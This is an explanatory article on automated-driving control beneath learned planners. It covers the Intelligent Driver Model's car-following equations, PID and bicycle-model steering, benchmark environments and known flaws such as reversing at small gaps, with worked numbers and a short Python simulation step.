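# The Intelligent Driver Model and PID controllers beneath learned driving planners

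## How driving is divided between a planner and its controllers

An automated car runs software that turns sensor readings into movements of the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake. Most of this software splits the work between a planner and a controller. The planner decides what the car should do over the next few seconds, such as follow the van ahead, move one lane left or stop at the line. The controller then works out how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake to carry out that plan. Over the past decade many developers have replaced hand-written planners with models trained on data. The controllers have changed much less, and many are still a formula of one or two lines.

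Two of these formulas are especially common. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which traffic researchers proposed more than twenty years ago, calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead (the leader) and the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. A PID controller calculates a correction from an error, the error's sum over time and its rate of change. It often steers the car, in which case the error is the car's sideways distance from the line it should follow.

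### One second of driving

The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the usual hierarchy. Route planning picks the roads from a map. A behavioural layer chooses the manoeuvre, given the traffic rules and the other road users nearby. Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory, a short series of positions, headings and speeds. At the bottom, feedback control keeps the car close to that trajectory. The hierarchy gets its information from perception, which finds other road users and predicts where they will go, and localisation, which estimates where the car is.

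The parts of a driving system run at different rates. *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, from the open-source driving system Autoware, gives reference rates observed while the software runs its tutorial. Perception sends predictions to the planner 10 times a second, localisation updates the car's position 50 times a second, the planner issues 10 trajectories a second and the controller issues 33 commands a second. A real vehicle may need different rates.

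When a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the planner produces a new trajectory every 2 metres, and the controller corrects the steering and speed every 60 centimetres. The route stays the same over a full second of driving because it does not depend on the surrounding traffic. Each command passes through what Autoware's *Control* page calls the vehicle command gate, then through the vehicle interface to the actuators, which turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Autoware gives no reference rate for this last link because it varies with the vehicle.

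Planners run more slowly than controllers because they have more to compute, according to *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018). A planner has to search through many possible paths around obstacles, so it uses a simple model of the car and runs at roughly 5 to 10 Hz (times per second). A controller has little to compute and runs at around 100 Hz, which lets it correct for the effects of gusts, slopes and errors in the model before they grow.

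This division also leaves the planner responsible for making the trajectory safe. The controller usually does not account for obstacles, so it will track a path into a parked car as accurately as a path around one. It also cannot follow a trajectory that requires more grip than the tyres have.

### Speed, steering and feedback

Engineers normally treat speed and spacing along the road (longitudinal control) separately from position across it (lateral control). The code in Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes* runs a lateral controller, then a longitudinal one, lets them exchange a little data and publishes a single combined command. The controllers use this data, for example, to keep a stopped car still until its front wheels have finished turning. The two problems are connected because a car on a curve of radius $R$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, so a steering angle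 that is harmless at 5 m/s may be impossible at 20 m/s.

Both kinds of control rely on feedback, as does a person adjusting a shower. They feel the water, turn the tap by an amount that depends on how far the temperature is from what they want, and feel the water again. They don't need to know how hot the boiler is. But hot water takes time to come through the pipe, and if they turn the tap faster than the water can respond, the temperature will swing between too hot and too cold. Delay causes the same kind of overcorrection in a car.

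A very simple case comes from highway-env, a small open-source simulator for training driving models. According to HighwayEnv's *Control* page, the speed of the ego vehicle (the car under control) follows

$$a = K_p (v_r - v)$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $v$ the current speed, $v_r$ the target speed and $K_p$ a constant called the gain. With a gain of 0.5 per second and a target of 25 m/s, a car at 20 m/s accelerates at 2.5 m/s², and one at 24 m/s at only 0.5. The push fades as the error closes. There is no term for the car in front, however. If the planner requests 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 20, this rule accelerates towards the lorry, and the IDM exists to supply what is missing.

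Controllers can also act before any error appears, which engineers call feedforward. Polack and colleagues combine feedforward with feedback to steer. Their steering angle is the sum of a value taken directly from the planner's prediction, updated every 100 milliseconds, and a PID correction for heading error, recomputed every 10 milliseconds.

### The kinematic bicycle model

To plan a path or simulate a car's response to a command, software needs a model of how steering moves the car. The most common is the kinematic bicycle model. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that neither slips. The resulting vehicle has to drive along a curve to change direction.

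Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, a simulator built from real recordings, use this version:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

The dots mean rates of change. The car is at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, and the two inputs are the angle $\delta$ of the front wheel and the acceleration $a$. $L$ is best read as the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The first two equations describe the car moving in the direction it points. The third describes it turning on a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta$.

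A Nissan Leaf has a wheelbase of 2.7 metres. If its front wheels are turned by 0.1 radians, a little under 6 degrees, the model puts it on a circle of radius 27 metres. At 10 m/s, its heading changes by about 21 degrees a second and its sideways acceleration is 3.7 m/s². At 20 m/s, the model gives the same circle, although the car would need a sideways acceleration of 14.9 m/s², which is one and a half times gravity and more than ordinary road tyres can provide.

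The equations above track the middle of the rear axle. Polack and colleagues track the centre of gravity instead, which sits a distance $l_r$ ahead of the rear axle and $l_f$ behind the front one. That point moves at a small angle $\beta$ to the car's heading $\psi$:

$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\delta\right), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta$$

and the position equations use $\psi + \beta$ in place of $\theta$. The page HighwayEnv's *Kinematics* has the same form with the centre of gravity halfway between the axles, so the fraction becomes one half.

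Polack and colleagues compared the kinematic bicycle model with a much more detailed simulated car and concluded that it holds while sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road and $g$ is gravity. On dry asphalt with $\mu$ near 1, that is about 4.9 m/s². Measurements on a real car were less favourable. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) drove an instrumented Leaf, started the model from the car's measured state every tenth of a second and let it predict the next five seconds. On steady circles, the sideways error averaged over those five seconds was 0.38 metres at 1.5 m/s², 1.20 metres at 4 m/s² and 2.88 metres at 6 m/s². The model consistently predicted too tight a circle because it ignores tyre slip, which makes a real car run wide. A model with simple tyre forces cut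 the error at 4 m/s² to 0.30 metres.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the steering angle needed to hold a curve and the other concerns the distance error that accumulates over five seconds without correction. A controller that measures the car's position dozens of times a second corrects the error long before then. But a planner or safety check that predicts five seconds ahead is exposed to the full error, and at 4 m/s², which is within the limit Polack and colleagues set, its predicted position could be off by a third of a lane.

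### Learned planners

A learned planner chooses a manoeuvre, a target speed or a path. It is a model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Some planners take a list of nearby vehicles as input. Others, called end-to-end systems, start from raw camera images and do their own perception. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers train them.

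Engineers train learned planners mainly by imitation. They collect recordings of human or expert driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the driver did. This scales well because recordings are plentiful. But good drivers rarely get into bad positions, so the recordings hold few examples of getting out of one. A small mistake therefore takes the car into a situation the network has hardly seen, where it makes a larger mistake. Developers counter this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data, or by training the network to copy a teacher program that reads the simulator's exact state while the network gets only camera images. However, the teacher may brake for a pedestrian the cameras cannot see, and the network is then trained to copy braking that nothing in its images explains.

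In reinforcement learning, the model drives in simulation and receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. The default reward in HighwayEnv includes up to 0.4 for speed, which rises linearly between 20 and 30 m/s. Because the model encounters the results of its own errors, it gets practice at recovering from them. Guan and colleagues consider reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation so far and see it mostly as a supplement to imitation.

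Large language models, the newest component, may label training data with questions and answers about a scene, accept instructions in words, or generate the trajectory directly. They have general knowledge that is hard to express as numeric labels, but they can be slow and can describe things that are not there. Guan and colleagues state plainly that persuasive explanations do not make a model a better driver if its trajectories are weak.

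### Why the older controllers remain

Some learned systems do without a separate controller, which appeals because there are fewer parts to build. PilotNet (2016) computed a steering angle directly from front-camera images, and TCP (2022) predicted both a trajectory and the control commands. Most recent systems still output waypoints, a short list of future positions, and use a controller to operate the pedals and steering wheel.

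Planners pass a list of positions to a controller largely because the list can be checked against the map, the other cars and a comfort limit before the car moves. A steering command alone is hard to interpret without knowing the speed and the vehicle. Another reason is that the planner and controller run at different rates. In highway-env, the learned policy acts once a second by default while the simulation runs at 15 steps a second, so a controller has to steer between the policy's decisions.

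The IDM and PID controllers also have far fewer parameters than a learned planner. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) lists the IDM's hand-chosen quantities as an acceleration limit, a target speed, a safety margin and an exponent. A PID controller has three gains. The deliberately simple learned planner in the same paper has two hidden layers of 512 units, which means several hundred thousand weights, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting them.

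A separate controller also makes planners harder to compare, because a well-tuned controller can hide a planner's weaknesses. Guan and colleagues therefore want researchers to report which controller they used and whether it was fixed or learned.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test runs the planner on a recorded drive and measures how far its plan is from what the recorded driver did, without using the plan to move the car. In the Bench2Drive benchmark, as *iPad* (2025) describes it, the open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned and expert positions over two seconds, sampled twice a second. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car and the next observation comes from wherever the car ends up, so errors affect later observations.

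Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can rank two planners in the wrong order. Dauner and colleagues show a case in which the IDM picks a different lane from the human driver and gets a poor open-loop score, although it stays safely on the road throughout. A learned planner picks the human's lane and scores well, but once it controls the car, its small errors add up and it leaves the road. Open-loop scores measure distance from one recorded driver, so they penalize good alternatives and do not test recovery from errors at all. Closed-loop results should count far more when judging safety, although they are only as good as the simulator's physics and traffic.

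Four test environments recur in this field:

- highway-env offers ten simplified driving tasks, among them motorway driving, merging and roundabouts. The learned model mostly picks from a short menu of actions, such as changing lane or speeding up, and IDM cars make up the default traffic on its motorway.
- CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator built on a game engine, and Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in it. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) gives its size as 220 test routes of about 150 metres each. Its Success Rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction, and its Driving Score combines distance completed with penalties, as *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.
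- nuPlan builds 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of real driving and gives the planner perfect perception. It has an open-loop mode and two closed-loop modes: in one the other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, and in the other the IDM drives them.
- HUGSIM reconstructs real streets from camera recordings so that a planner receives near-photographic images from wherever it has driven. It has more than 400 scenarios, some with cars that deliberately try to hit the ego vehicle.

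nuPlan and HUGSIM both follow waypoints with a linear quadratic regulator rather than PID. This feedback rule chooses corrections that minimise a weighted sum of tracking error and control effort. Both simulators then move the car with the kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip, so a swerve that real tyres could not hold may succeed in either. HUGSIM's ordinary traffic also follows the IDM where detailed maps exist and otherwise drives at constant speed. A planner can therefore do well in several of these environments by coping with IDM vehicles, which are more predictable than human drivers.

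## Computing acceleration behind another car

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing developed the IDM in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to explain how German motorway traffic breaks down near junctions, hills and closed lanes. They had detector data from about 100 breakdowns and needed simulated cars that would jam in the same ways as real ones. Their simulations reproduced the main kinds of congestion in the data, even though all the simulated cars were identical and only one parameter varied along the road.

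Treiber and Kesting point out in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* that the formula also suits real cars, because adaptive cruise control sensors measure its three inputs (speed, gap and speed difference). They report that engineers have run a modified version in cars on test tracks and public roads. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counted 3,458 citations of the original paper by May 2025, more than for any other classic car-following model.

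### What earlier models lacked

In the optimal velocity model of 1995, each gap $s$ has a suitable speed $V(s)$, and the car adjusts towards it over a time $\tau$:

$$\dot v = \frac{V(s) - v}{\tau}$$

The formula does not include the leader's speed, so a car 50 metres behind a lorry accelerates identically whether the lorry is moving or parked. According to Treiber and colleagues, simulated cars with typical parameters avoid crashing only if $\tau$ is below 0.9 seconds. Real drivers take roughly 10 seconds to adjust their speed in town and 40 on a motorway. With $\tau$ that short and a desired speed of 30 m/s, a car starting on an empty road would accelerate at more than 30 m/s².

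Gipps' model of 1981 prevents crashes by computing the highest speed from which the car could still stop if its leader suddenly braked to a halt, and keeping the car at or below that speed. But in the simplified form that Treiber and Kesting present, the acceleration jumps between full acceleration, zero and full braking. The model also uses the same braking rate in every situation. Setting it to the hardest braking the car can manage makes every stop at a traffic light an emergency stop, but with a comfortable rate the car may hit a leader that brakes harder.

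### The two equations

The IDM replaces these jumps with a smooth function:

$$\dot v = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap and $s^*$ the desired gap, which depends on how fast the car is going and how fast it is closing in:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The speed difference $\Delta v$ is the car's speed minus the leader's, so it is positive when the gap is shrinking. The other symbols are parameters, and the table lists their original values beside the defaults in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, which controls the traffic in highway-env.

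| Parameter | Meaning | Original value | highway-env default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h | the vehicle's target speed, up to the lane's limit |
| $T$ | time headway | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | gap when stationary | 2 m | 5 m plus a car length |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how late acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 | 4 |

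The 1 in the acceleration equation stands for full acceleration. The equation subtracts a speed term, $(v/v_0)^\delta$, which grows as the car nears its desired speed, and a gap term, $(s^*/s)^2$, which grows as the car nears its leader. The car holds its speed when the two terms add up to 1 and brakes when they add up to more.

The desired gap has three parts. The first, $s_0$, is the distance the car keeps even in a stationary queue. The second, $vT$, grows with speed and adds 32 metres at 20 m/s. The third increases the gap when the car is catching up with its leader and reduces it when the leader is pulling away. The original paper included a fourth term for dense traffic but set it to zero.

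The equation for $s^*$ needs one correction in practice. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind a leader doing 30 m/s. The term $v\Delta v/(2\sqrt{ab})$ is then −91 metres, which makes $s^*$ −57 metres. Squaring $s^*$ in the acceleration equation removes the minus sign, so the car brakes at 2 m/s² even though its leader is pulling away. *Explanation of observed features of self-organization in traffic flow*, an earlier paper on the model by Treiber and Helbing, avoids this by replacing $vT + v\Delta v/(2\sqrt{ab})$ with zero whenever it is negative. With that limit, the same car accelerates at 0.6 m/s². Treiber and Kesting keep the limit, but highway-env's code omits it.

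### Free road, steady following and small gaps

On an empty road the gap is so large that its term vanishes, leaving $\dot v = a[1 - (v/v_0)^\delta]$. With the original values, the car accelerates at 0.73 m/s² from rest, 0.68 m/s² at 60 km/h and 0.38 m/s² at 100 km/h. Treiber and colleagues calculate that it takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h. An average car can do that in 10 to 20 seconds, but they wanted to model everyday driving rather than the car's limit. A larger $\delta$ keeps the acceleration high for longer. With $\delta = 1$ it falls linearly with speed, and with a very large $\delta$ the car accelerates at the full rate until it reaches $v_0$.

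In steady following, both cars drive at the same speed and neither accelerates. Setting $\dot v$ and $\Delta v$ to zero and solving for the gap gives

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta}}}$$

At 20 m/s, the numerator is 2 + 32 = 34 metres. The desired speed is 33.3 m/s, so $(v/v_0)^4$ is 0.13, and the square root of the remaining 0.87 is 0.93. The equilibrium gap is therefore 36.4 metres. It exceeds 34 metres because the speed and gap terms must sum to 1 for the car to hold its speed, which leaves only 0.87 for the gap term.

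This excess is negligible in slow traffic but grows quickly near the desired speed. At 30 m/s, $s_0 + vT$ is 50 metres and the equilibrium gap is 85 metres. *SEIDM* (Yao and Luo, 2026) simulated cars with a desired speed of 100 km/h in traffic moving at 95 km/h. The cars settled 102.67 metres apart, although $s_0 + vT$ was 44 metres. Setting $T$ to 1.6 seconds therefore produces a 1.6-second gap only when traffic is well below the desired speed.

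A gap can also be too small while the speeds match, typically because another car has just cut in. The part of $s^*$ that depends on $\Delta v$ is then zero, and the car brakes at roughly $a(s_0 + vT)^2/s^2$, an inverse-square form like the repulsion between two like charges. If a car at 20 m/s suddenly has half its equilibrium gap, the full equation gives −1.9 m/s², which is slightly more than comfortable braking. Treiber and colleagues also simulated a car at 40.5 km/h that started 10 metres behind its leader instead of the proper 20. It dropped back to 20 metres without overshooting. When they raised $b$ to 10 m/s², the gap oscillated before it settled.

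Very small gaps produce extreme decelerations. Treiber and Kesting give the example of a car travelling at 120 km/h, with $a$ at 1 m/s² and $T$ at 1 second, when another car at the same speed cuts in 10 metres ahead. The desired gap is 35.3 metres, so the equation gives −12.5 m/s², which is harder braking than ordinary tyres can deliver. A human driver would ease off and let the gap open. Treiber and Kesting attribute the overreaction to the model's design, which is meant to prevent a crash even if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill, something human drivers assume won't happen.

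### Braking for a standing obstacle

The part of $s^*$ that contains $\Delta v$ controls how the car brakes for something slower. It is easiest to understand for a stationary obstacle, such as the end of a queue. A car that brakes at a constant rate from speed $v$ stops within the distance $s$ if that rate is at least

$$b_{\text{kin}} = \frac{v^2}{2s}$$

Treiber and colleagues divide this needed deceleration by the comfortable one to get the ratio $\beta = b_{\text{kin}}/b$. The car can stop comfortably if $\beta$ is below 1, and the situation is an emergency if it is above 1.

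For a fast approach, $v\Delta v/(2\sqrt{ab})$ is much larger than $s_0 + vT$, and the gap term outweighs the rest of the acceleration equation. Dropping the smaller terms and setting $\Delta v = v$, because the obstacle is stationary, leaves

$$\dot v \approx -a\left(\frac{v^2}{2\sqrt{ab}\,s}\right)^2 = -\frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{v^2}{2s}\right)^2 = -\frac{b_{\text{kin}}^2}{b} = -\beta\, b_{\text{kin}}$$

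The desired gap contains a square root so that the maximum acceleration $a$ cancels. The car brakes at $\beta$ times the required rate, which is harder than necessary in an emergency and gentler than the required rate otherwise.

Both deviations push the needed deceleration towards $b$. Treiber and Kesting show this by differentiating $v^2/(2s)$ with respect to time, using the braking rule above and the fact that the gap shrinks at speed $v$:

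$$\frac{d b_{\text{kin}}}{dt} = \frac{v\, b_{\text{kin}}}{s\,b}\,(b - b_{\text{kin}})$$

The needed deceleration $b_{\text{kin}}$ falls when it is above $b$, because the right-hand side is then negative, and rises when it is below $b$. In an emergency, a car that braked at exactly the needed rate would have to keep braking that hard all the way to the obstacle, with no margin. Braking harder at the start gives it some margin. When there is plenty of distance, the car can brake lightly at first and more firmly later.

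This behavior depends on the square in the gap term. If the equation used $s^*/s$ unsquared, with the constant in front adjusted to match, the car would always brake at exactly $b_{\text{kin}}$ and would never correct an emergency. Treiber and colleagues warn that an exponent of 1 or less leads to collisions.

Treiber and Kesting illustrate the rule with a traffic light that turns red when a car doing 54 km/h is 60 metres away. The car needs to decelerate at 1.9 m/s² to stop in time. With $b$ = 1 m/s², this is an emergency, and the simplified rule gives a deceleration of 3.5 m/s². With $b$ = 4 m/s², the rule gives only 0.9 m/s², and the driver leaves most of the braking until later. A smaller $b$ therefore makes the car brake earlier, and $b$ does not limit how hard the car can brake.

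The terms dropped from the derivation make the full model more cautious. In Treiber and Kesting's simulation of a car approaching a distant obstacle, the deceleration rises towards $b$ without reaching it, then fades as the car stops $s_0$ short of the obstacle. The argument assumes that the car responds without delay and can brake as hard as the equation requires. In their review, Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the model as collision-free only within the physical limits of braking.

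### Braking for a slower leader

Now consider a car at 30 m/s that is 60 metres behind a leader doing 20 m/s. If the leader holds its speed, the car only needs to lose 10 m/s before the gap closes, and a constant deceleration of $\Delta v^2/(2s)$ = 100/120 = 0.83 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. This is half the comfortable rate. The IDM with its original values gives something very different:

$$s^* = 2 + 48 + \frac{30 \times 10}{2\sqrt{0.73 \times 1.67}} = 186 \text{ m}$$

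$$\dot v = 0.73\left[1 - 0.9^4 - \left(\frac{186}{60}\right)^2\right] \approx -6.8 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Treiber and Kesting put comfortable braking below 2 m/s². They put emergency braking at up to 10 m/s² on a dry road and about 6 m/s² on a wet one. The car would be braking as hard as a wet road allows when light braking could be enough.

Part of the difference arises because braking at 0.83 m/s² brings the car to the leader's speed just as their bumpers meet. To finish at the equilibrium gap of 36.4 metres, the car must lose its extra speed while the gap closes by only 23.6 metres, which requires constant braking of 2.1 m/s².

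Most of it comes from the product $v\Delta v$. This equals $\Delta v^2$ for a standing obstacle but is larger for a moving leader. The braking rule then uses $v\Delta v/(2s)$ in place of $b_{\text{kin}}$, which here gives 2.5 m/s² instead of 0.83. If the leader brakes to a stop at 1.67 m/s², it needs 12 seconds and 120 metres. The car behind then has 60 + 120 = 180 metres in which to stop from 30 m/s, which takes exactly 2.5 m/s². The equation thus gives the braking appropriate to a leader that is about to stop, even when the leader is cruising.

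Since 2.5 m/s² is 1.5 times $b$, the emergency rule multiplies it by 1.5, which gives 3.7 m/s². The rest of the increase comes from $s_0 + vT$, which adds 50 metres to the 136 metres for closing speed before the sum is squared. This raises the braking to 7.0 m/s². The free-road term reduces it by 0.25 m/s².

Treiber and Helbing's description of the braking strategy does not quite match the equation. They write that drivers keep to a deceleration of $b$ unless $\Delta v^2/(2s)$ exceeds $b$. The example is an ordinary situation by that test, yet the equation gives a deceleration of four times $b$. When the leader is moving, the equation predicts what the car will do better than the description does.

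The hard braking is brief. If the car responds at once, its deceleration falls to 6.0 m/s² after a tenth of a second and to 2.6 m/s² after a full second, when it is travelling at 25.6 m/s, 52.5 metres behind the leader. A car that had followed the IDM all along would not have needed to brake this hard, because at these speeds it starts to slow 317 metres behind the leader. Hard braking is needed when the leader appears suddenly, after a lane change or a late detection, or when a planner hands over to the IDM too late.

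### The model as a loop

In a simulator, a program finds the leader, computes the acceleration, limits it and moves the car, many times a second. In Python, with positions measured at the front bumper, one pass could look like this:

```python
def idm_step(ego, leader, dt):
    if leader is None:
        gap, dv = 1000.0, 0.0
    else:
        gap = max(leader.x - leader.length - ego.x, 0.1)
        dv = ego.v - leader.v

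    extra = ego.v * T + ego.v * dv / (2 * sqrt(a * b))
    desired = s0 + max(0.0, extra)
    acc = a * (1 - (ego.v / v0)**delta - (desired / gap)**2)
    acc = max(acc, -6.0)

    if ego.v + acc * dt < 0:
        ego.x -= ego.v**2 / (2 * acc)
        ego.v = 0.0
    else:
        ego.x += ego.v * dt + 0.5 * acc * dt**2
        ego.v += acc * dt
```

The leader is the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane. If there is no leader, the guide *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* recommends setting the gap to 1,000 metres, which makes the gap term negligible. It represents a red light as a stationary vehicle of zero length at the stop line, which is removed when the light turns green. While a car is changing lanes, highway-env computes an acceleration for each of the two lanes and uses the lower one.

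The floor of 0.1 metres prevents a division by zero if two cars touch. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, has a similar floor in its IDM code. highway-env clips the acceleration to between −6 and 6 m/s², so the −6.8 m/s² from the example would become −6. A clip is necessary because no car can brake at 12.5 m/s² on ordinary tyres, but it also removes the extra braking that the emergency rule depends on. The car will hit a standing obstacle if stopping in time requires harder braking than the clip allows.

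The final lines hold the acceleration constant during the time step, a method known as the ballistic update, and keep a stopping car from rolling backwards. Treiber and Kanagaraj (2014), in *Comparing Numerical Integration Schemes for Time-Continuous Car-Following Models*, found that the ballistic update always performed better than the simpler Euler method, which ignores the acceleration when it updates the position. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which computes the acceleration several times per step, was worth the extra computation only when the traffic had no abrupt events such as stops. Bishi, Bowman and Miller (2026), in *Beyond corridor averages*, simulated 12 hours of traffic on a Californian motorway. Changing the method altered the match with detector data by less than 1%, but the ballistic run took 17.5 minutes and the Runge–Kutta run took 50.9.

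The guide recommends time steps below half a second. The step also acts as a small reaction time, because the car cannot respond to a change until the next pass. Treiber and Kanagaraj put the effective delay at half the step, so a step of 0.1 seconds adds a delay of 0.05 seconds. In a real car, the program stops after clipping the acceleration and sends it to the engine and brakes. The sensors then measure the next speed and gap, and their delay adds to that of the brakes.

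## Tuning the car-following rule and finding where it breaks

The original IDM parameter values suit simulations meant to produce traffic jams. A controller for a real car needs different values because passengers feel changes in acceleration and the sensors and brakes take time to respond. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, adapted the model for adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The table gives their values for cars and the effect of raising each one.

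| Parameter | Value for ACC | Benefit of a higher value | Cost of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1.5 s | more time to respond | fewer cars per lane |
| $a$ | 1.4 m/s² | disturbances fade along a line of cars | brisker, less comfortable acceleration |
| $b$ | 2.0 m/s² | less slowing far from an obstacle | later and harder braking |
| $s_0$ | 2 m | more room when stationary | longer queues |
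| $v_0$ | 120 km/h | following gaps closer to $s_0 + vT$ | higher speed on an empty road |

### What each setting costs

The time headway $T$ has the largest effect on both safety and road capacity. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, report that the standard ISO 15622 recommends 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Kesting and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of cars that can pass per second in one lane:

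$$Q = \frac{v_0}{v_0 T + l + s_0}$$

where $l$ is the length of a car. With 5-metre cars at 120 km/h, the limit is about 3,560 cars an hour for $T$ = 0.8 seconds, 2,100 for 1.5 seconds and 1,490 for 2.2 seconds. Real capacity is lower, partly because IDM cars leave larger gaps near their desired speed.

A headway of 0.8 seconds leaves little margin. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower responds half a second later and can brake at only 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of about 34 metres, 15 for the delay and 19 for its weaker brakes. A headway of 0.8 seconds provides 26 metres, including $s_0$, so the cars collide, whereas 1.5 seconds provides 47 metres, which is enough.

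Kesting and colleagues vary the parameters with traffic conditions instead of using one compromise setting. Their simulated cars reduce $b$ by 30% when approaching a jam, so they brake earlier. At a bottleneck they cut $T$ by 30% and raise $a$ by half, and when leaving a jam they halve $T$ and double $a$. When 20% of the cars did this, the road carried about 7% more traffic before the flow broke down. Raising $a$ without shortening $T$ had no such effect. However, halving a $T$ of 1.5 seconds gives 0.75 seconds, which is below the ISO range.

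A planner can cause hard braking by abruptly lowering the desired speed $v_0$. If a car is doing 30 m/s and $v_0$ drops to 20 m/s, the free-road term alone gives $1.4 \times (1 - 1.5^4)$ = −5.7 m/s², which is close to emergency braking, even on an empty road. Lowering $v_0$ gradually prevents this. According to Zhou and colleagues, Treiber and Kesting's Improved IDM also removes the exaggerated braking above the desired speed.

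### Fitting the model to recordings

Engineers can also estimate the parameters from recordings by searching for the values that make a simulated car follow the recorded leader as the real follower did. In their review, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing gaps rather than speeds or accelerations. One measurement a second is enough, but each recording should last at least 300 seconds. $T$ explains most of the variation in how well the model fits. The parameters also interact, so a good fit does not mean that each value is right.

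A fitted model reproduces the recorded driver's behavior, including any habit of following too closely. That is useful for simulating traffic, but a controller needs a headway based on its own delay and the car's brakes. Raju (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Car-Following Models and Controller Formulations*, notes that traffic studies often ignore the controller that executes the car-following model's output. Raju fits the IDM to recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, then tunes a separate speed controller beneath it, since the two together determine how the car responds.

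### Testing the collision-free claim

Kesting and colleagues write that the IDM is safe even with $T$ set to zero, because it has no reaction time. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) examines the equations behind such claims and shows that the model is not well-posed. From some physically possible starting states, the equations do not have exactly one solution that lasts for the whole simulation.

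Take a car standing 1.5 metres behind a stationary leader, with $s_0$ = 2 metres. Its speed and the speed difference are zero, so the desired gap is just $s_0$:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{2}{1.5}\right)^2\right] = -0.78a$$

If a standing car starts with a gap below $s_0$, its acceleration is negative and it reverses. Such gaps are common after lane changes and at on-ramps.

The speed can also diverge. When Albeaik and colleagues shortened the gap to 1 metre, the simulated car's speed went to minus infinity after about 1.06 seconds. With an exponent of 4, the speed term is positive whether the car moves forwards or backwards. Once the car is reversing faster than $v_0$, the term that would slow it if it were moving forwards makes it reverse even faster.

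Their example uses a desired speed of only 1 m/s, and their more general proof requires one below about $s_0/T$, roughly 1.25 m/s with the original values, so neither covers a car with motorway settings. But the model produces unrealistic accelerations at very small gaps whatever the desired speed. With the original values, a car standing 10 centimetres behind its leader would get −291 m/s², which a simulator has to handle.

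The car does not hit the leader in any of these cases, because it moves away from it. Albeaik and colleagues prove that the gap stays above zero for as long as a solution exists, provided the leader does not reverse. The collision-free claim therefore holds for the equation, but not for a car with delayed or limited brakes.

### Repairs and the effect of clipping

The simplest repair is to stop the car from moving whenever its computed speed is negative. This works badly if the program keeps the negative speed in memory, because that speed must rise to zero before the car can move again. In one of Albeaik and colleagues' simulations, the follower waited so long that the gap grew to about 8.5 metres. The limit on the desired gap from the previous section does not help either, because a standing car closer than $s_0$ to the car ahead still reverses.

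Another repair multiplies the gap term by a factor that falls to zero as the car stops. This prevents reversing, but at a standstill only the free-road term remains, so the car creeps forwards. If the factor falls from 1 to 0 as the speed drops from 0.1 m/s to 0, a car 1.5 metres behind a stationary leader would creep at about 5 centimetres a second. Albeaik and colleagues' proof for this version assumes that the leader keeps moving.

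The most practical fix is to set the acceleration to zero when the car is stationary and the gap is below $s_0$. Albeaik and colleagues prove that if the leader stops only a finite number of times, this version has a unique solution and the car never reverses. The Python loop in the previous section does nearly the same thing by setting the speed to zero whenever a step would make it negative.

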